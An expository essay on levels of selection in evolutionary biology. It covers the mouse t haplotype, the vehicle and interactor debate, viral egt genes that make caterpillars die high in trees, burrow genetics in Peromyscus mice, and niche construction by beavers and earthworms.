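Sperm cells are the clearest example of an interactor. Each one swims, or fails to swim, as a whole, and this affects which version of the chromosome reaches the egg. One can also treat the chromosome region itself as an interactor, since its products act on sperm that carry the rival version and the inversions hold its parts together. Selection at this stage strongly favours t. It later goes against t in embryos, where two copies are fatal, and in adult males, which win or lose territories. At both of these later stages, the whole mouse is the interactor.

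Groups may also be interactors, but only if t makes the group do worse. When small groups lose t by chance, that is only drift. Groups with many carriers could, for example, lose so many embryos that they sent out fewer migrants. With the sterilising kind of t, a small group in which every male had two copies could not breed at all. Van Boven and Weissing model the conflict between sperm, individuals and groups in *Segregation distortion in a deme-structured population*. Lloyd (2000) recounts in *Groups on Groups* that Lewontin used t in 1970 to argue that selection can operate at several levels at once.

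The term "vehicle" fits a +/t male less well, because a vehicle is supposed to work as a unit for the replicators inside it. A sperm cell does this for its one set of chromosomes, and a +/+ mouse does it for both of its sets. A +/t male carries two rival versions of chromosome 17 and disables half of his sperm, which benefits one version, so it is hard to say that he works as a unit for both.

Bodies usually work well as vehicles because the genes in them pass to new bodies by the same route. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, explain why a gene like t needs sex and outbreeding to spread. In an asexual line, a harmful gene can't move into a healthier line and declines along with its carriers. A stick insect that reproduces without mating is therefore a better vehicle than a mouse in this respect. Jalasvuori (2012), in *Vehicles, Replicators, and Intercellular Movement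 of Genetic Information*, finds the same pattern in bacteria. A bacterium's main chromosome depends on the cell's survival, whereas some viruses copy themselves inside the cell and destroy it as they leave.

### Why Dawkins wanted to bury the vehicle

In 1994 the biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that groups, as well as organisms, could be vehicles of selection. Dawkins replied in a short commentary, *Burying the Vehicle*, that he had coined the word to do away with the concept.

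Dawkins meant that biologists had taken the individual body for granted. Calling it a vehicle let them ask whether selection always needed one, and he thought it did not. He argued that a replicator needs effects that influence its own copying, but that these can be spread over several bodies or levels, with no single discrete thing that deserves to be called a vehicle. For example, t damages sperm that do not contain it, and other genes have effects well beyond the body that carries them. So arguing over whether groups were vehicles seemed to him to miss the point.

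Hull could not treat interactors as optional in this way, because by his definition they distinguish selection from drift. He also disliked the word "vehicle" because it suggests that genes steer organisms. An interactor only has to affect, as a whole, what gets copied, and doesn't have to be built for the good of anything.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Dawkins also required effects on the world, and a mutation with no effects would not be under selection on either account. They differ over Hull's phrase "cohesive whole". If a replicator's effects are scattered, Dawkins could describe the selection without naming any whole that undergoes it, but Hull could not. Hull's term seems more useful for t, because it allows selection to favor different outcomes among sperm, mice and perhaps groups. "Vehicle" assumes that the whole serves the replicators it carries, and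 t does not fit that assumption.

### Lloyd's four questions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lloyd adds her questions about benefit and adaptation to Hull's two roles, making four questions. Each question has a different kind of answer for the t haplotype.

| Question | Answer for the t haplotype |
|---|---|
| What is the interactor? | Sperm, embryos and adult mice; possibly groups |
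| What is the replicator? | The t haplotype, as one piece |
| What benefits in the long run? | The line of t copies, if anything |
| What has the adaptations? | The t haplotype, which has the poison and antidote |

Dawkins's answer to the third question depends on more than survival. As Lloyd reads him, a beneficiary must also start the chain of causes that leads to its own success, so he picks genes over species and lineages, even though those also last a long time.

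The fourth answer is the unusual one. Lloyd distinguishes a weak sense of "adaptation", meaning any result of selection, from a strong sense, meaning a feature that looks like good engineering for its owner. A poison with a matching antidote looks like good engineering, but it would be odd to call it an adaptation of the mouse, which loses sperm and embryos to it. The piece of chromosome is what has an adaptation in the strong sense.

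Groups show the opposite combination. If groups without t send out more migrants, and this helps to keep t rare, then groups are interactors. But they have evolved no mechanism for keeping t out, and their only advantage is that they lack a harmful gene. The American geneticist Sewall Wright insisted on this distinction in 1980, complaining that critics had refuted selection for the *advantage* of groups and then behaved as if they had refuted all selection *among* groups.

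Two of those critics later accepted the point. George Williams wrote in 1985 that selection among populations must play some role in evolution, though not in producing adaptations. John Maynard Smith conceded in 1987 that he might have been partly responsible for "some semantic confusion". He had used "group selection" only for groups isolated enough to evolve as units, while others used it for any selection that acted on groups.

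### Whether gene frequencies only keep the books

Sober and Lewontin made a different objection to gene-centred accounts in 1982. They argued that selection normally acts on organisms, and that gene frequencies record the result. Any evolutionary change shows up as a change in gene frequencies, but that doesn't mean genes caused it, just as a ledger records a business deal without causing it.

Their main example was sickle-cell anaemia. People with two ordinary alleles (AA) are vulnerable to malaria. People with one sickle-cell allele (AS) are largely protected, and people with two (SS) have a severe anaemia that usually kills them young if untreated. Suppose that in a malarial region 90 percent of AA children, all AS children and no SS children survive. Each allele's survival rate then depends on how common S is.

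| Share of S alleles | S copies that survive | A copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90.1% |
| 9.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 93% |

When S is rare, nearly every copy is paired with an A and protects its carrier, so S spreads. When S is common, many copies are paired with another S and are lost. When S makes up 9.1 percent of the alleles, the two alleles do equally well and their shares stop changing. If we look only at the alleles, there is no selection at this point, yet 9 percent of the children die of malaria or anaemia in every generation. Sober and Lewontin added that S has no consistent effect for selection to act on, since it protects a child who has one copy and kills a child who has two, and an average of these effects describes neither.

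The biologist Ernst Mayr also held that selection acts on whole organisms, never on genes by themselves. He disliked the word "interactor" and in 1997 proposed "selecton" for a cohesive individual or social group whose properties lead selection to favour it. Lloyd calls the selecton remarkably similar to an interactor.

In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher replied to Sober and Lewontin by proposing to treat the other allele in the pair as part of the environment. The S allele does better than an A would when paired with an A, and worse when paired with another S, but its effect within each environment is consistent. Dark wings likewise help a moth in a sooty wood and harm it in a clean one, and selection still acts on wing colour. On this account, selection acts on the alleles in both environments at the balance point, and the two effects cancel out. Sterelny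 and Kitcher concluded that the same process can have several correct descriptions, and that there is no fact about which level is the real one.

This reply works as arithmetic, because splitting the average recovers everything lost in it. It is less clear that the reply makes the organism dispensable. We have to know how AA, AS and SS children fare to know that "beside an A" and "beside an S" are the environments that matter. Lloyd makes a similar point against philosophers who treat selection as pure statistics. She argues that anyone who picks the classes that predict how a population will change has already assumed something about the interactors.

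The t haplotype counts against the bookkeeping objection as a general claim. If gene frequencies recorded only how organisms fare, we could predict them from a complete record of which mice survived and how many pups they had. In Bruck's model, +/t mice do exactly as well as +/+ mice and t/t embryos die, so from that record we would expect t to go extinct. Instead, it spreads until two-thirds of the adults carry it. Sober and Lewontin accepted distorters like t as real cases of selection on genes. One could still reply that the gene frequencies record selection among sperm, but that reply gives up the special status of organisms and accepts Hull's view that interactors need not be organisms.

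### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes are about words. Calling a mouse a vehicle, an interactor or a selecton doesn't change how many pups it will have. Maynard Smith admitted that much of the quarrel over group selection was also about words. Lloyd wrote in 2000 that both camps had largely accepted the same models of selection among groups. She also noted that Dawkins had endorsed selection among species in 1989 while still rejecting models of group selection with the same structure.

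Sober and Lewontin disagree with Sterelny and Kitcher about what it takes for something to be a cause. The dispute is not quite verbal, but further study of malaria would not settle it, because both sides predict the same frequencies of S and would agree on what each person died of.

Hull held that anything taking part in selection, whether a gene, an organism or a species, had to be an individual, meaning roughly a bounded and unified thing with a place in space and time. More recently, Prieto has rejected this view, which he calls the Individuality Assumption. He argues that something can fill a role in selection without being an individual in any significant sense. He also notes that the debates about units of selection and evolutionary individuals have developed largely separately.

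A group of ten mice is a good test of this. It has a boundary while the dominant male keeps strangers out, but when he dies, outsiders move in. By most standards the group is a poor example of an individual. It might still be an interactor, if the presence of t makes some groups fail. Prieto's view allows this straightforwardly, while Hull would have to decide how much cohesion an interactor needs. Peter Godfrey-Smith is stricter and speaks of group selection only when groups reproduce as groups. Otherwise he prefers to say that individual mice do better or worse depending on their neighbours.

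How much groups matter to t is still a question of fact that depends on how mice move. If migrants from many groups mix before they settle, the differences between groups largely disappear in each generation. If new groups are founded by mice from a single old one, groups without t tend to give rise to more groups without t, and selection among groups can be much more effective. Montgomery Slatkin and Michael Wade analyzed this contrast for groups in general in 1978. For house mice, the answer also depends on the transmission rate in the wild, how often females mate with more than one male, and how much carrying t handicaps a male defending a territory.

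## A virus gene that makes caterpillars climb: the extended phenotype

The t haplotype's poison harms sperm that don't carry t, but the damage stays inside one mouse. A gene can also affect an animal of a different species. Dawkins used the term "extended phenotype" for a gene's effects outside the body that carries it, provided those effects influence the gene's own spread. The clearest experiment on this idea involves a virus that infects the spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth.

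Healthy spongy moth caterpillars feed in the trees at night. By day they hide in bark crevices or climb down to the soil, where birds are less likely to find them. Caterpillars infected with a baculovirus, a large DNA virus of insects, instead climb to the top of the tree shortly before they die. Their bodies then liquefy and release millions of virus particles. Biologists have known about this "tree-top disease" since at least 1891.

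### Removing egt and putting it back

Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, suspected that a virus gene called *egt* makes infected caterpillars climb. The gene encodes an enzyme, EGT, that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The team compared six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with a working *egt*. Two others had an unrelated gene inserted into *egt*, a different one in each, which stopped *egt* from working. In the last two, the team had removed the inserted gene and restored *egt*.

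Researchers infected newly moulted caterpillars and placed each one in a tall plastic bottle, with food at the bottom and a fibreglass screen to climb on. Caterpillars infected with natural strains of the virus died high up, while those whose virus lacked a working *egt* gene died at the bottom. Caterpillars infected with a virus in which *egt* had been restored also died high up. Genetic engineering can accidentally damage other genes, but if such damage had kept the caterpillars low, restoring *egt* would not have made them climb.

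In this species, *egt* seems to stop infected caterpillars from coming down rather than make them climb. Caterpillars behaved alike in the early and middle stages of infection whether or not the virus carried the gene. Late in the infection, those without viral *egt* went back down and died at the bottom, while the others stayed up.

EGT's effect on the moulting hormone may explain this. Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, point out that spongy moth caterpillars feed in the canopy but move down to moult. If EGT blocks moulting, it may also stop the caterpillars from moving down.

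Blocking the moult also benefits the virus because caterpillars stop eating when they moult. An infected caterpillar that doesn't moult keeps eating and grows larger than normal. The review *Baculoviruses* reports a yield of more than 10 million occlusion bodies, the protein packages that contain the virus, per milligram of caterpillar.

Dying high up probably helps the virus spread, because rain can wash it onto the leaves below. National Geographic's *Liquefying virus uses one gene to make caterpillars climb* adds that healthy caterpillars turn into adults high in the tree. The females can't fly, so they walk over contaminated bark and may contaminate their eggs. But Hoover and colleagues measured where caterpillars died and didn't measure how many others each corpse infected, and most of the virus tends to stay close to the corpse even when it rains. Selection may have favoured *egt* mainly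 because it increases the yield of virus, in which case dying high up would be a side effect.

### The same gene in other caterpillars

Han and colleagues repeated the test in another moth, the beet armyworm, using that species' own virus. Caterpillars with the ordinary virus stayed low in their jars for about 52 hours, then climbed and died near the top. Those with a virus lacking *egt* died low down, almost all of them before the others started climbing. Caterpillars also died low down when the researchers deleted only the gene's start signal, which blocked production of the enzyme but left the rest of the gene in place.

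The team concluded that *egt* keeps this caterpillar alive long enough to climb, and that other virus genes probably cause the climbing itself. In a separate survival test, however, caterpillars with the *egt*-deleted virus lived for 65 hours on average, compared with 74 to 76 hours for those whose virus had a working *egt*. If 65 hours is typical, many should have had time to start climbing, so early death may not be the whole explanation.

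Other combinations of virus and caterpillar gave different results:

| Virus | Caterpillar | Effect of removing *egt* |
|---|---|---|
| Spongy moth virus | Spongy moth | Dies low |
| Beet armyworm virus | Beet armyworm | Dies low, and sooner |
| Alfalfa looper virus | Beet armyworm | No change in height |
| Alfalfa looper virus | Cabbage looper | No change in height |

The two beet armyworm rows are the most informative because only the virus differs between them. They show that *egt* is not a general climbing gene. A different virus gene, *ptp*, makes silkworms and some other infected caterpillars wander more, but removing it does not affect how high they climb.

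### What a gene "for" an effect means

*egt* is a gene "for" dying high only in the sense that spongy moth caterpillars die higher when their virus has a working copy than when it doesn't. The gene doesn't specify how to climb a tree, and the caterpillar's own genes helped build its legs, eyes and nerves. Like the claim that the peppered moth has a gene for dark wings, this claim is about a difference, and it can hold for one virus but not another.

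*The extended phenotypes*, a critique of Dawkins's argument, objects that he leaves out the host's bodily systems, without which such parasite genes could not exist. *Baculoviruses manipulate host lipid metabolism via adipokinetic hormone signaling* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows the importance of one such system in the cotton bollworm, where infection increases the activity of two hormones that release energy from fat. When the researchers silenced the caterpillar's genes for these hormones, or for their receptor, infected caterpillars crawled less and died lower down.

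This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a virus gene produces climbing by itself, but Dawkins's definition doesn't require a gene to act alone. If bollworms differed in these hormone genes, the caterpillar would also have genes "for" dying high when infected. Even then, the virus's genes could spread from the corpse, while the caterpillar's genes would die with it.

Dawkins used this condition to keep the concept from covering everything. An architect's genes may distantly influence a building, but its design doesn't make the architect's particular alleles more or less common. He therefore did not count buildings as extended phenotypes of architects.

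### From houses to hosts to cuckoos

Dawkins (1982), in *The Extended Phenotype*, built up to cases like the caterpillar over three chapters, beginning with things that animals make. In some species of caddis fly, the larva lives underwater in a tube it builds from small stones. Suppose that some larvae inherit a tendency to choose darker stones and that fish overlook darker tubes. Alleles for dark stones would then spread in the same way as alleles for dark wings. Genes affect the stones through proteins, nerve cells and behaviour, but they also affect wings through a long chain of causes. Dawkins saw no reason to stop tracing a gene's effects at the animal's skin.

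The next chapter is about parasites. A parasite lives in its host somewhat as a caddis larva lives in its house, but the host is alive and has genes of its own. If a larva's genes can affect the shape of its stone house, a parasite's genes can also affect its host's living tissue. Hairworms, for example, grow inside crickets but mate in water, and infected crickets jump into water. In 1982 biologists mostly inferred such genetic effects from behaviour. Hoover and colleagues could test for one by changing a single gene.

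Finally, Dawkins argued that a parasite can manipulate its host without living inside it. A cuckoo chick in another bird's nest induces its foster parents to feed it, so cuckoo genes affect the behaviour of birds that don't carry them. He summed this up in a "central theorem" that an animal's behaviour tends to maximise the survival of the genes for that behaviour, whether or not those genes are in that animal's body. This is only a tendency because hosts also evolve, and selection favours caterpillars and foster parents that resist manipulation.

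### Burrows in deer mice

Dawkins's first step requires that genetic differences affect what animals build. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra tested this with two closely related North American species of mice in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice* (2013). Deer mice dig short, simple burrows, while oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel to a nest and then a second tunnel that stops just below the surface, apparently as an escape route from snakes.

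The burrows of wild oldfield mice at eight sites averaged 181 centimetres in total length. Their depth varied with the soil, but their length did not. The mice don't seem to learn the design, because laboratory-raised mice that had never touched sand dug the burrow typical of their species. Each mouse spent about 46 hours in an enclosure with 700 kilograms of packed sand, and the researchers then made a foam cast of its burrow.

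The team mated one female deer mouse with one male oldfield mouse. All 13 hybrid offspring dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as those of oldfield mice. The team then mated these hybrids with deer mice and got 272 offspring, each with an even chance of inheriting the oldfield version of any given gene. If one place in the genome controlled a feature, about half of these mice should show it. If a feature required the oldfield version at three places, only one mouse in eight should show it fully.

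Of the mice, 46 percent dug escape tunnels, and 13 percent, or 36 mice, dug entrance tunnels as long as those of oldfield mice. Using 526 genetic markers, the team found three chromosome regions associated with entrance length and a fourth associated with the escape tunnel. At each of the first three regions, one oldfield copy lengthened the entrance by about 3 centimetres. Mice with an oldfield copy at the fourth were 30 percent more likely to dig an escape tunnel. The four regions are on different chromosomes, and some mice dug a long entrance without an escape tunnel, while others dug an escape tunnel without a long entrance.

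The three regions for entrance tunnels together explain about 15 percent of the variation in tunnel length. Weber and colleagues estimate that roughly 24 percent of the variation is genetic, so these regions may account for more than half of the genetic part. The region for escape tunnels explains only 6 percent of the variation in whether mice dig one. A region can contain many genes, so the study did not identify individual genes for burrowing the way Hoover's team identified *egt*.

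The study shows that differences in DNA affect the shape of a burrow. To call the burrow an extended phenotype in Dawkins's strict sense, we would also need to know that its shape affects which alleles spread, and the study didn't compare the survival of mice with different burrows. In all four DNA regions, the oldfield mouse version added length or a tunnel. This pattern is consistent with natural selection, but it comes from only four regions.

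### Manipulation or illness

An infected animal might behave strangely just because it is ill. Some evidence supports this explanation in the caterpillar, since *egt* affects moulting and time of death as well as how high the caterpillar climbs. Hoover and colleagues themselves suggested that a low level of moulting hormone might keep infected caterpillars healthier for longer, so they could go on looking for leaves.

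One way to test this is to see whether other diseases have the same effect. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Behavioral Phenotypes and Transcriptomic Reprogramming in Lymantria dispar Larvae*, infected spongy moth caterpillars with the virus, a bacterium or a fungus and put them in cylinders 60 centimetres tall, lit from above. Those with the virus stayed higher than uninfected ones from 24 to 72 hours after infection. Those with the fungus were higher only at 48 hours, and those with the bacterium were only slightly higher, at 72 hours.

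Zhai and colleagues concluded that climbing is not a general response to severe infection. That seems too strong, because the caterpillars with the virus may have been sicker than those with the bacterium or the fungus. At 72 hours, the virus accounted for 21 to 26 percent of the RNA sequences from caterpillars infected with it, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the bacterium and about 2 percent for the fungus. These figures are hard to compare, however, because the method tends to miss bacterial RNA.

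The direction of movement is better evidence. *Baculovirus infection triggers a positive phototactic response in caterpillars* (2015) reports that infected beet armyworms move towards light before they die. They died near the top of the jar when the lamp was above it and at the bottom when the lamp was below. Healthy caterpillars didn't change their height in this way. General weakness would not explain this difference, although an illness could conceivably alter an insect's response to light.

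Behaviour that stops and starts is also hard to attribute to illness. Ants infected with the lancet liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm, climb plants and clamp their jaws onto a leaf or petal, where grazing animals may swallow them. According to *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics* (2026), they stay attached during the cooler hours of the day and night, and the change is reversible. An ant that was just too weak to walk home would be unlikely to recover whenever the weather warmed.

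A behaviour can be both a symptom of illness and a manipulation by the parasite. Even if Han and colleagues are right that *egt* works in the beet armyworm by delaying death, the gene still determines whether the caterpillar dies high or low. If height helps the virus spread, selection can favour *egt* for that reason. To show that selection has done so, researchers would need to compare how many new infections result from otherwise similar corpses at different heights.

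### Other genes behind host manipulation

Most parasites are harder to engineer than viruses, so the evidence for particular genes in them is less direct. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* make infected ants leave their nest, climb a plant and bite onto it before dying. In *The First of Us*, Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025) studied a fungal gene that is about 350 times as active during this climb as when the fungus grows in a laboratory medium. The gene encodes a small protein that binds to a protein in nerve cells. Ants injected with the small protein spent longer near citronella, a smell that normally repels them. They also clustered less with other ants and touched them less often with their antennae.

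This fits the early stage of the disease, when infected ants lose contact with the colony. But the injections did not reproduce the climb or the bite, and the team did not remove the gene from the fungus and put it back. There is even less evidence for many other candidates. *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target* (2025) describes computer predictions that 16 fungal proteins and peptides bind to 33 receptors in ants, but such predictions don't show that any of these molecules changes an ant's behavior.

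*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, weakens rodents' fear of the smell of predators. It has genes for an enzyme involved in making dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use as a signal. In *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (2025), rats' behaviour changed more when their parasites expressed these genes more strongly. But every genetically modified strain, even those engineered to overproduce the enzyme, had a weaker effect than the natural parasite. The genes seem to contribute to the behaviour, but they can't be the only cause.

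### The caterpillar as a vehicle for the virus

These cases weaken the argument that the organism is the natural vehicle, because a gene's effects can extend beyond the body that contains it. That is why Dawkins wanted to discard the concept of the vehicle. A longer burrow can help spread the alleles that cause it, even though the burrow isn't part of a mouse. Whether the burrow could also be a replicator is a separate question.

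An infected caterpillar can pass on its own genes only if it becomes a moth and breeds, whereas the virus's genes spread from its corpse. By the time it dies in the treetop, the caterpillar is a vehicle for the virus and no longer for the genes that built it. Hull's term "interactor" is easier to apply here than "vehicle". The caterpillar dies as a whole at a particular height, and it is an interactor for the virus if that height affects which viruses spread.

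The replicator is the virus's DNA, including *egt*. Almost all baculoviruses that infect moths and butterflies have this gene, which suggests that it has been copied accurately for a long time. Nobody controls the copying in the wild. Hoover's team chose which versions of the virus to compare, but the copying still took place inside the caterpillars' cells.

Bodies still matter for working out how selection acts on *egt*. If one caterpillar contains viruses with and without the gene, both kinds end up at the same height when it dies, and both benefit from the climb. Selection for height can favour *egt* only if the viruses within a caterpillar tend to be alike, so that caterpillars with more *egt* die higher than others. The same issue arose with the t haplotype in groups of mice. Dawkins may be right that *egt* needs no vehicle of its own, but predicting whether it will spread still requires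 knowing which viruses share a caterpillar.

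## Beaver dams: extended phenotype or niche construction

Beavers dam streams with branches, stones and mud, and the water behind the dam spreads into a lake. According to *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction* (Laland and Sterelny, 2006), the dam alters the river's flow, nutrient cycling, the decay of dead plants and the land along the banks, and so changes which plants and animals live there. Families of beavers often maintain a dam for decades. *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations* (Lehmann, 2007) mentions dams that beavers have passed down for up to hundreds of years.

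A beaver dam affects every beaver on the lake, including some born long after the builders died, whereas the virus gene *egt* changes where one caterpillar dies, a few days after infection. Dawkins treated the dam as an extended phenotype, an effect of beaver genes that helps those genes spread. The biologists John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman think this account is incomplete, because the lake also affects how later beavers evolve.

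### The dam as an effect of beaver genes

In *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins suggested that beavers benefit from a lake because it gives them a longer shoreline. A beaver on a narrow stream soon uses up the trees close to the bank, and walking further overland is slow and dangerous. On a lake, it can swim to more trees. If one allele leads beavers to build slightly better dams than a rival allele does, and its carriers therefore raise more young, that allele spreads. The lake is then part of the allele's phenotype, just as a moth's dark wings are part of the phenotype of the allele that darkens them.

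This works only if the benefits go to carriers of the dam-building allele more than to carriers of its rival. Suppose that building a dam means a pair of beavers raises one fewer offspring, and that a lake lets every pair living on it raise two more. A pair with a lake to itself gains one offspring overall. If a second pair moves in and doesn't build, the builders still gain one, but the newcomers gain two. The allele for building then becomes less common on that lake, although its carriers may still out-reproduce beavers elsewhere that have no lake. Ducks and fish that use the lake don't affect this comparison, because they don't carry rival beaver alleles.

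Beavers live in families, so many beavers that share a lake also share the builders' genes. But the dam-building alleles are hypothetical. Nobody has removed such a gene from a beaver and put it back, as Hoover's team did with the viral gene *egt*.

### The lake as an inheritance

Niche construction occurs when organisms change environments in ways that alter selection on themselves, their descendants or other species. The idea goes back to essays that Richard Lewontin wrote in the early 1980s. He objected to the view that the environment sets problems and organisms evolve to solve them. George Williams defended that view in 1992, writing that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa". Beavers are an obvious difficulty for it because their dams flood the valleys they live in.

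Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), in *Niche Construction*, begin by stating that organisms play two roles in evolution. They carry genes, surviving and reproducing under whatever selection their environment exerts, and they also change that environment. Their definition of niche construction is very broad and covers an animal's choice of where to live as well as what it builds.

Odling-Smee introduced the term "ecological inheritance" in 1988 for the changed environment that organisms leave to later generations. On this view, a young beaver inherits its parents' lake as well as their genes. The lake may favour alleles unrelated to building, such as those for swimming well or for resisting parasites that thrive in still water. Once most beavers build dams, lakes become the environment in which selection acts on all their other genes.

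Dawkins could agree with all of this. The disputed claim is that niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, comparable in importance to natural selection.

### A model with two genes

*The evolutionary consequences of niche construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1996) presents a mathematical model of this feedback, in which one gene affects a resource in the environment and the resource affects selection on a second gene. A simplified version, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how this produces delays.

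The first gene determines whether an animal adds to the resource. Let p be the share of animals that do (the builders), and let R be the amount of the resource, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. In each generation a tenth of the resource decays, and the builders replace up to a tenth of the maximum:

R′ = 0.9R + 0.1p.

The second gene has two alleles, A and a. Selection favors A when R is above one half and a when R is below it. Each generation, selection multiplies the ratio of A to a by exp(0.2 × (2R − 1)), so the ratio falls by 18 percent when there is no resource (R = 0) and rises by 22 percent when the resource is at its maximum (R = 1).

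Now suppose that A starts at 50 percent, that every animal builds for 30 generations, and that building then stops completely.

| Generation | Builders | Resource | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 52% | 33% |
| 17 | 100% | 83% | 52% |
| 30 | 0% | 96% | 90% |
| 37 | 0% | 46% | 94% |
| 60 | 0% | 4% | 46% |

A becomes rarer for the first seven generations, even though every animal is building, because the resource is still scarce. A takes about 17 generations to recover its original share, and this delay is the time lag. When building stops, the resource is close to its maximum and takes seven generations to fall below one half, so A keeps spreading although there are no builders left. Laland and his co-authors call this momentum. They also found inertia, in which a population in a stable state takes longer, or needs stronger selection, to leave it.

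In their models, selection also acts on the first gene, so the share of builders changes gradually. Momentum still occurs because, in the equation above, the resource changes by 0.1 × (p − R) each generation. It therefore keeps growing as long as p is greater than R, even if p has begun to fall.

*Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, by Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, presents a later version of the model in which the resource can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the organisms. In the models, niche construction can also spread an otherwise harmful allele to the whole population. In the example, A is harmful wherever the resource is scarce, but 30 generations of building make it by far the more common allele.

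A building allele can spread this way even when building reduces the builder's fitness. Laland and Sterelny cite a model by Silver and Di Paolo in which A does best where there has been a lot of building, so the same animals tend to carry both alleles. As selection favours A, the building allele spreads with it.

The second gene can belong to a different species. Aphids cause their host plants to put more of the amino acid cysteine into the sap. In some of the bacteria that live inside aphids, mutations have disabled a gene for making cysteine, apparently because the sap already supplies enough.

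These models use the ordinary mathematics of population genetics, and both genes change in frequency because of natural selection. They add a variable for the state of the environment, which depends on what earlier generations did. The models don't establish how often such delays matter in nature, and although the beaver inspired them, they don't use measurements of its genes.

### Dawkins and Laland in 2004

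Laland challenged Dawkins directly in a 2004 article, *Extending the Extended Phenotype*, arguing that Dawkins had traced genes' effects on the world but neglected how the changed world in turn acts on other genes.

Dawkins replied in *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* that "niche construction" confused two things. A beaver's dam is an adaptation, because selection has shaped dam building for the benefits dams bring. Dawkins was willing to call this construction, and regarded it as a special case of the extended phenotype. Many other effects on the environment are by-products that selection has not shaped in this way, and for these he proposed "niche changing". He wanted the phrase "niche construction" "abandoned forthwith" because it invited people to treat by-products as adaptations.

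He also rejected the idea that causes run in a circle between organisms and environments, writing that "cyclical causation" left him cold. He argued that causation runs only from genes to bodies, because an experimenter who alters a gene may change the body, but one who alters a body doesn't change its genes to match.

Laland and Sterelny answered that this is true of bodies but not of environments. If beavers flood valleys generation after generation, and lakes favour some alleles over others, then flooding precedes changes in those alleles and is correlated with them. They added that the genes for building may owe their success to earlier construction. Birds' nests, for example, evolved through many small changes, each altering the selection on the next.

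The two sides describe different effects. Dawkins is right that draining a lake doesn't change any beaver's DNA, but Laland and Sterelny are also right that it could change which beavers survive, and so which alleles are common a hundred years later. Dawkins's test, applied to one animal at a time, can't detect the second effect, which appears only in a population over generations.

Dawkins's distinction between constructing a niche and changing it is more useful because it separates effects that selection has shaped from those it has not. Biologists need that distinction to explain why dams look so well designed. By-products can still be important. The oxygen that cyanobacteria released as a by-product of photosynthesis changed the conditions of life for nearly everything that evolved afterwards.

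### Earthworms and soil

Earthworms are a harder case for both accounts. Charles Darwin described their effects on soil in an 1881 book. Worms burrow, drag leaves and other plant matter underground, mix it with mineral soil and leave casts on which microbes grow. Over many generations this changes the soil's structure and chemistry. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman point out in their 1996 article *Niche construction* that present-day worms inhabit an environment that past generations have radically altered.

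The changed soil probably affects selection on the worms. Laland and Sterelny suggest that skin structure and the amount of mucus might evolve in response.

For Dawkins, soil improved by worms is an extended phenotype only if worm alleles spread *because* they improve the soil. A worm that burrows gets food and shelter at once, and those benefits may be enough to explain why it burrows. The better soil comes later and helps any worm that lives there, whichever alleles it carries. If so, the soil is a by-product and not an extended phenotype, for the same reason that a building is not an extended phenotype of its architect. But the changed soil could still favour worms with a different kind of skin. The concept of the extended phenotype does not cover such a cause, which seems the best argument for having a second concept, niche construction.

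Laland and his colleagues need more evidence. Worms clearly change the soil, and the soil plausibly changes selection, but it is an inference that the worms' skin and mucus evolved in response. A good test would compare related worms that have lived for different lengths of time in worm-worked soil.

Whether soil improvement is a by-product also depends on how far worms travel. If they stay close to where they hatched, the worms that later benefit from the soil may well be descendants of those that improved it. Selection could then favour working the soil because of its later effects.

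### When selection can favour benefits after death

Lehmann worked out the conditions for this in an article published online in 2007 and in print in 2008. The two-gene models had concentrated on how a changed environment affects other genes. Lehmann asked how selection acts on the gene that causes the change when some of the benefits come after the builder has died.

In his model, animals live in groups of N, and some of their young move to other groups. An allele with a small effect on building spreads if

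s + (1/N) × Σ (s_kt × P_kt) > 0.

Here s is the effect of building on the builder's number of offspring, and is negative if building leaves it with fewer. s_kt is the total effect on the animals living at place k, t generations later. P_kt is the probability that an animal there inherited its copy of the gene from a member of the builder's group, and 1/N is the probability that this member was the builder. The sum covers all places and all future generations.

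In an example with groups of four, a fifth of the young leave for distant groups. Building gives the local group a total benefit of b in the next generation, and this benefit shrinks by 10 percent in each generation after that. The first term of the sum is 0.8b/4, or 0.2b. Each later term is 0.72 times the one before, because 90 percent of the benefit remains and 80 percent of each line of descent stays in the group. The terms add up to 0.2b/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.71b, so selection favours building if the builder loses less than this by building. If four-fifths of the young leave instead, the limit drops to about 0.06b.

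Benefits to neighbours in the builder's own generation don't appear in the formula because, in this model, the neighbours' extra offspring compete with the builder's relatives for the same few places, which cancels the benefit. So if a dam disappeared with its builder, a costly tendency to build could not spread. In a population where the young mix completely, P_kt is close to zero and only the effect on the builder's own offspring counts. Selection can then favour an allele that eventually drives the population extinct.

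Lehmann applied the same reasoning to animals that use up a resource. Restraint can evolve only if leaving some of the resource uneaten makes more than that amount available later, and enough of those who later eat it are the animal's descendants. The reasoning also covers harm, as when some bacteria release poisons that kill competing strains. If a poison outlasts the cell that made it, selection can favour making it even if this reduces the cell's own survival or reproduction, provided its later victims are less likely than average to be the cell's descendants.

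The model assumes that selection is weak and that all adults die after breeding once, which beavers don't do. Lehmann expects that overlapping generations would usually strengthen selection for lasting benefits, because relatives would spend more time together.

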